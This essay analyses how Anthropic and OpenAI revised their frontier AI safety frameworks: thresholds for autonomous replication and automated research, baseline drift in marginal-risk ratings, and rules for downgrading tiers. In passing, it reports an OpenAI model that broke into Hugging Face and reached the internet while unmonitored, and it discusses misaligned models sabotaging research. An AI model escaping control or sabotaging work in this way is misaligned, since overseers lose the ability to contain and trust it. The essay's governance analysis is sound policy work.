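Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to other computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In 2023, Anthropic would have automatically strengthened its safeguards if a model reached an early form of this ability. Since October 2024, reaching that level has only prompted more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the threshold while still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that that level of ability did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

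Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests after disclosing that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It argued that a three-month cycle pushed staff to prioritize frequent tests over good ones. That is plausible, but with a longer interval, a model could become considerably more capable before anyone tests it again.

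In March 2025 Anthropic replaced its promise about tests for the next level with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. The old promise had the useful side effect of forcing the company to think about the next danger before it had a model to sell, and the new one allows that thinking to start later.

The February 2026 edition made the largest changes. According to GovAI, the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one covers only the next. The new policy also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without giving a reason. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer expect the risks from those weapons to be catastrophic. A reader who saw no nuclear rating for a new Claude model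 couldn't tell whether Anthropic had found the model safe or stopped assessing that risk.

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It counts the filters it built to meet ASL-3 among the successes of the old approach, because a fixed requirement had pushed staff to build them. But it thought some higher-level requirements might be impossible for a company to meet alone. It cited a RAND study, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

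### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a lasting definition. Until February 2026, the company had two. A model crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new edition kept only the upper threshold, defined as the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year".

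Readers could take that to mean that AI had doubled either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. In April, Anthropic said it meant the pace. In July, it dealt with the case where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down.

Under the July wording, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. One is that it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

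- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

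The arithmetic of "double the rate" is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient:

baseline year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computation

two baseline years: 9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain has to be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold. If computation still only triples, better methods must supply the other 81 / 3 = 27-fold gain, which is three years' worth of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. If AI only doubled the pace of improvement in methods, the total gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or one and a half times the baseline rate, which is below the threshold.

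Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and AI restores the old rate. AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It argues that the slowdown from other causes could keep cancelling the speed-up from AI, so the trend might continue unchanged. This follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, where each generation of models speeds up the creation of the next.

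But a company in that position would depend on its models for half its progress, and a misaligned model would have many opportunities to sabotage the work. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which partly covers this. Warning time is still a problem, because a change in the rate of progress takes months to measure, and AI that can replace every researcher at the company is a very late sign. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, though it had just removed one of that kind, the entry-level researcher threshold.

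### Learning from experience or moving the line

A sympathetic reader would conclude from this record that Anthropic is learning. It wrote its first thresholds when models were mainly chatbots, and some of those thresholds predicted danger poorly. It has logged every change and given a reason for most. It also applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could have argued that the evidence was too weak to require them.

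The timing and direction of Anthropic's revisions may raise suspicion. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that required the standard. On 10 February 2026 it said that ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming increasingly difficult, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The April and July rewordings also both resolved an ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to cross.

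The dates are weaker evidence than they look. A developer learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so revisions should cluster then under either reading. Anthropic also gave specific reasons for the insider change. It thought weapons knowledge was more likely to spread through many users getting past a model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

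Four kinds of evidence would do more to separate the readings:

- **The same models under both rules.** Anthropic could state whether each new Claude model would have crossed AI R&D-4. If successive models would have crossed it and nothing happened, the revision removed a warning.
- **The date of the decision.** Drafts that predate a model's test results would suggest that the results did not cause the change. Outside evaluators with employee-like access could check this without publishing the drafts.
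- **The direction of later changes.** A company that is learning should sometimes find that a threshold was too high.
- **The reason for the change.** New evidence about attackers or safeguards supports a new threshold. Evidence that the old one was expensive to meet doesn't, although it may be a reason to ask governments for help.

GovAI adds an argument against the suspicious reading. When crossing a threshold triggers a very burdensome safeguard or a pause, the company has an incentive never to admit crossing it, so looser consequences could produce more honest ratings. This can be tested too. If the argument is right, Anthropic should now declare crossings more readily than before.

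The change to autonomous replication looks like learning. The February 2026 rewrite fits neither reading very well, because Anthropic said it was giving up promises it no longer thought it could keep alone. Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first, then decided that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would follow. That is fair for the pause commitment, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, which required a written case and no outside cooperation. Anthropic had just published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 under a separate promise, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold, so it could have kept AI R&D-4 with modest effort.

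### OpenAI's promised revision

OpenAI promised on 18 August 2026 to revise its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. OpenAI said the revision would bring together its new safeguards across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models could do and where they would run. OpenAI had reason to revise the framework, because it said little about models that do damage inside the company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

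OpenAI had apparently not published a new framework by early December. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September under the existing framework. On 28 September it released early guidelines for safety cases and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Its November account of how it manages risk from training to deployment describes current practice. A separate governance document from May 2026 covers its legal duties in California and the EU and was not meant to be the new framework.

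OpenAI still used the old categories and thresholds when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes the release notice, which links to the April 2025 edition. Both models are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026). Astra is also High for AI self-improvement, while Sol falls below that threshold.

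Three and a half months is not long for rewriting such a document, and keeping the old definitions in the meantime lets readers compare the new models with earlier ones. OpenAI also tightened its practice without waiting for the revised text. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them reached the internet.

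OpenAI's rules are now spread over several posts, and it is unclear which of them are binding. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. On 20 September, the work continued for two and a half hours after a person began checking an alert. If that alert was top-priority, staff missed the target, but nobody outside the company can say whether the target was a rule or an aspiration. A revised framework should specify which statements are binding.

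It's also unclear who is revising the tiers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Marginal risk and baseline drift

OpenAI's self-improvement rating for GPT-6.2 Astra depends on a comparison with 2024. If OpenAI had compared the model only with GPT-6 Astra, released two and a half months earlier, the difference might have looked too small to matter.

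Marginal risk, which depends on what is already available, is still the right measure for some decisions, such as whether to withhold a model when a free one gives attackers the same help. Anthropic's risk reports estimate both overall and marginal risk. According to GovAI, Anthropic's board and oversight trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends partly on the marginal estimate.

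The danger is baseline drift, in which assessors judge each new model against a baseline that includes earlier models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are then 10 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 10 a year. Suppose also that each new model raises the chance of success by 40% over the model before it, and that a scheme raises a model's tier if it at least doubles the chance.

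| Model | Chance compared with the previous model | Chance compared with no AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 14 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times (1.96) | 20 |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 27 |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times | 38 |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 5.4 times | 54 |
| 6 | 1.4 times | 7.5 times | 75 |
| 7 | 1.4 times | 10.5 times | 105 |

Suppose each new model increases risk by 40% over the one before it. A scheme that compares each model only with the last would never raise the tier, even as expected deaths rose more than tenfold. With a fixed baseline, the third model would reach a higher tier. If two companies took turns releasing these models, each could truthfully say with each release that it had added only 40% to a risk its rival had already created.

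The WHO can use a moving baseline because old variants die out and people become immune to them. Old AI models, especially open-weight ones, remain available, so the hazard tier should use a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023. Anthropic's current research threshold is ambiguous on this point. If "the rate we'd expect" included the help that AI already gives, the baseline would rise with every generation of models. The more natural reading excludes that help, and one extra clause would make that explicit.

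With a fixed baseline, however, every new release would be in the upper tier by the seventh model, and the tier would carry as little information as "VOC" did when every Omicron descendant had the label. The remedy is to add a higher tier, perhaps at ten times the original chance, and leave the old threshold unchanged. Resetting the baseline to the latest model would sort new releases just as well, but it would make a tenfold increase in danger look normal.

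### When a tier should come down

ECDC removes a variant from its list when the variant no longer circulates, when it has circulated for a long time without affecting the overall situation, or when evidence shows that it has no worrying properties. Only the last reason applies fully to AI, because it corrects a mistake about the hazard. The table suggests which reasons should lower a model's hazard tier and which should only relax the precautions around it.

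| Reason | Lower the hazard tier? | Relax the precautions? |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests show that the model can't do what assessors feared | Yes | Yes |
| An equally dangerous model is freely available | No | Some, if an outside evaluator confirms the match |
| Defenders have repaired the weaknesses the model could exploit | No | Yes, in that domain |
| The model is old or few people use it | No | No |
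| The developer has withdrawn the model and deleted every copy of the weights | No, but mark it "withdrawn" | Yes |

Lowering a tier should require evidence that the risk is somewhat below the threshold for raising it. If a developer raised a model's tier at a 5% probability of danger and lowered it at 4.9%, small changes in test scores would move the tier up and down repeatedly, and hospitals and security teams would soon stop reacting. Lowering the tier only below 2%, for example, would prevent this, but some harmless models would keep unnecessary safeguards for longer. Developers therefore need a reasonably quick way to present new evidence.

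A cautious first step is to relax the rules for well-understood cases and keep them for the rest, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. For example, a developer could let vetted laboratories use a biology model with fewer filters and watch what happens before extending that access to everyone.

### Rules for changing the rules

Publishing dated editions is the easiest requirement to meet, and Anthropic largely meets it. It publishes each new edition on or before the day it takes effect and keeps a log of changes. Its policy page has marked-up comparisons for most minor revisions, but not for the February 2026 rewrite, when readers most needed help. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have worked better.

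Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. Publishing a rule on the day it takes effect gives outsiders no time to object. Requiring 30 days' notice before loosening a requirement would let evaluators and employees comment. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

Developers should also judge a model by the rules in force when its final tests begin, unless later rules are stricter. Under this rule, Anthropic could have removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its security standard in May 2025, but the change would have applied to the next model, not Claude Opus 4. Any suspicion about the motive would have been much weaker.

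When a threshold changes, the developer should apply the old and new criteria side by side for a fixed period, perhaps a year or the next three models. The results would show whether the new wording clarified the old criterion or replaced it. This requires extra testing, but many tests can serve both criteria. If the developer can no longer apply the old criterion, which is sometimes the reason for dropping it, the developer can say so and publish the evidence it would have used.

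An expiry date on the framework would make revision routine. If OpenAI's April 2025 edition had expired after twelve months, the company would have had to review its undefined response to Critical models in April 2026, almost four months before it announced that Astra might be one. The old rules should stay in force until new ones replace them, because otherwise a developer could escape its commitments by missing the deadline. Scheduled reviews would also reduce the number of small changes. Five editions in less than five months is a lot for a regulator or journalist to follow, even if each is an improvement.

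The last step in revising a tier is to rate older models again. Otherwise, the same label would mean different things for old and new models. Rating every model ever released would be wasteful, so a developer could start with those that people still use or can download, and run a quick test to find the ones near the new threshold. The public register should then list each model's old and new tiers, and whether the model, the threshold or the scheme changed.
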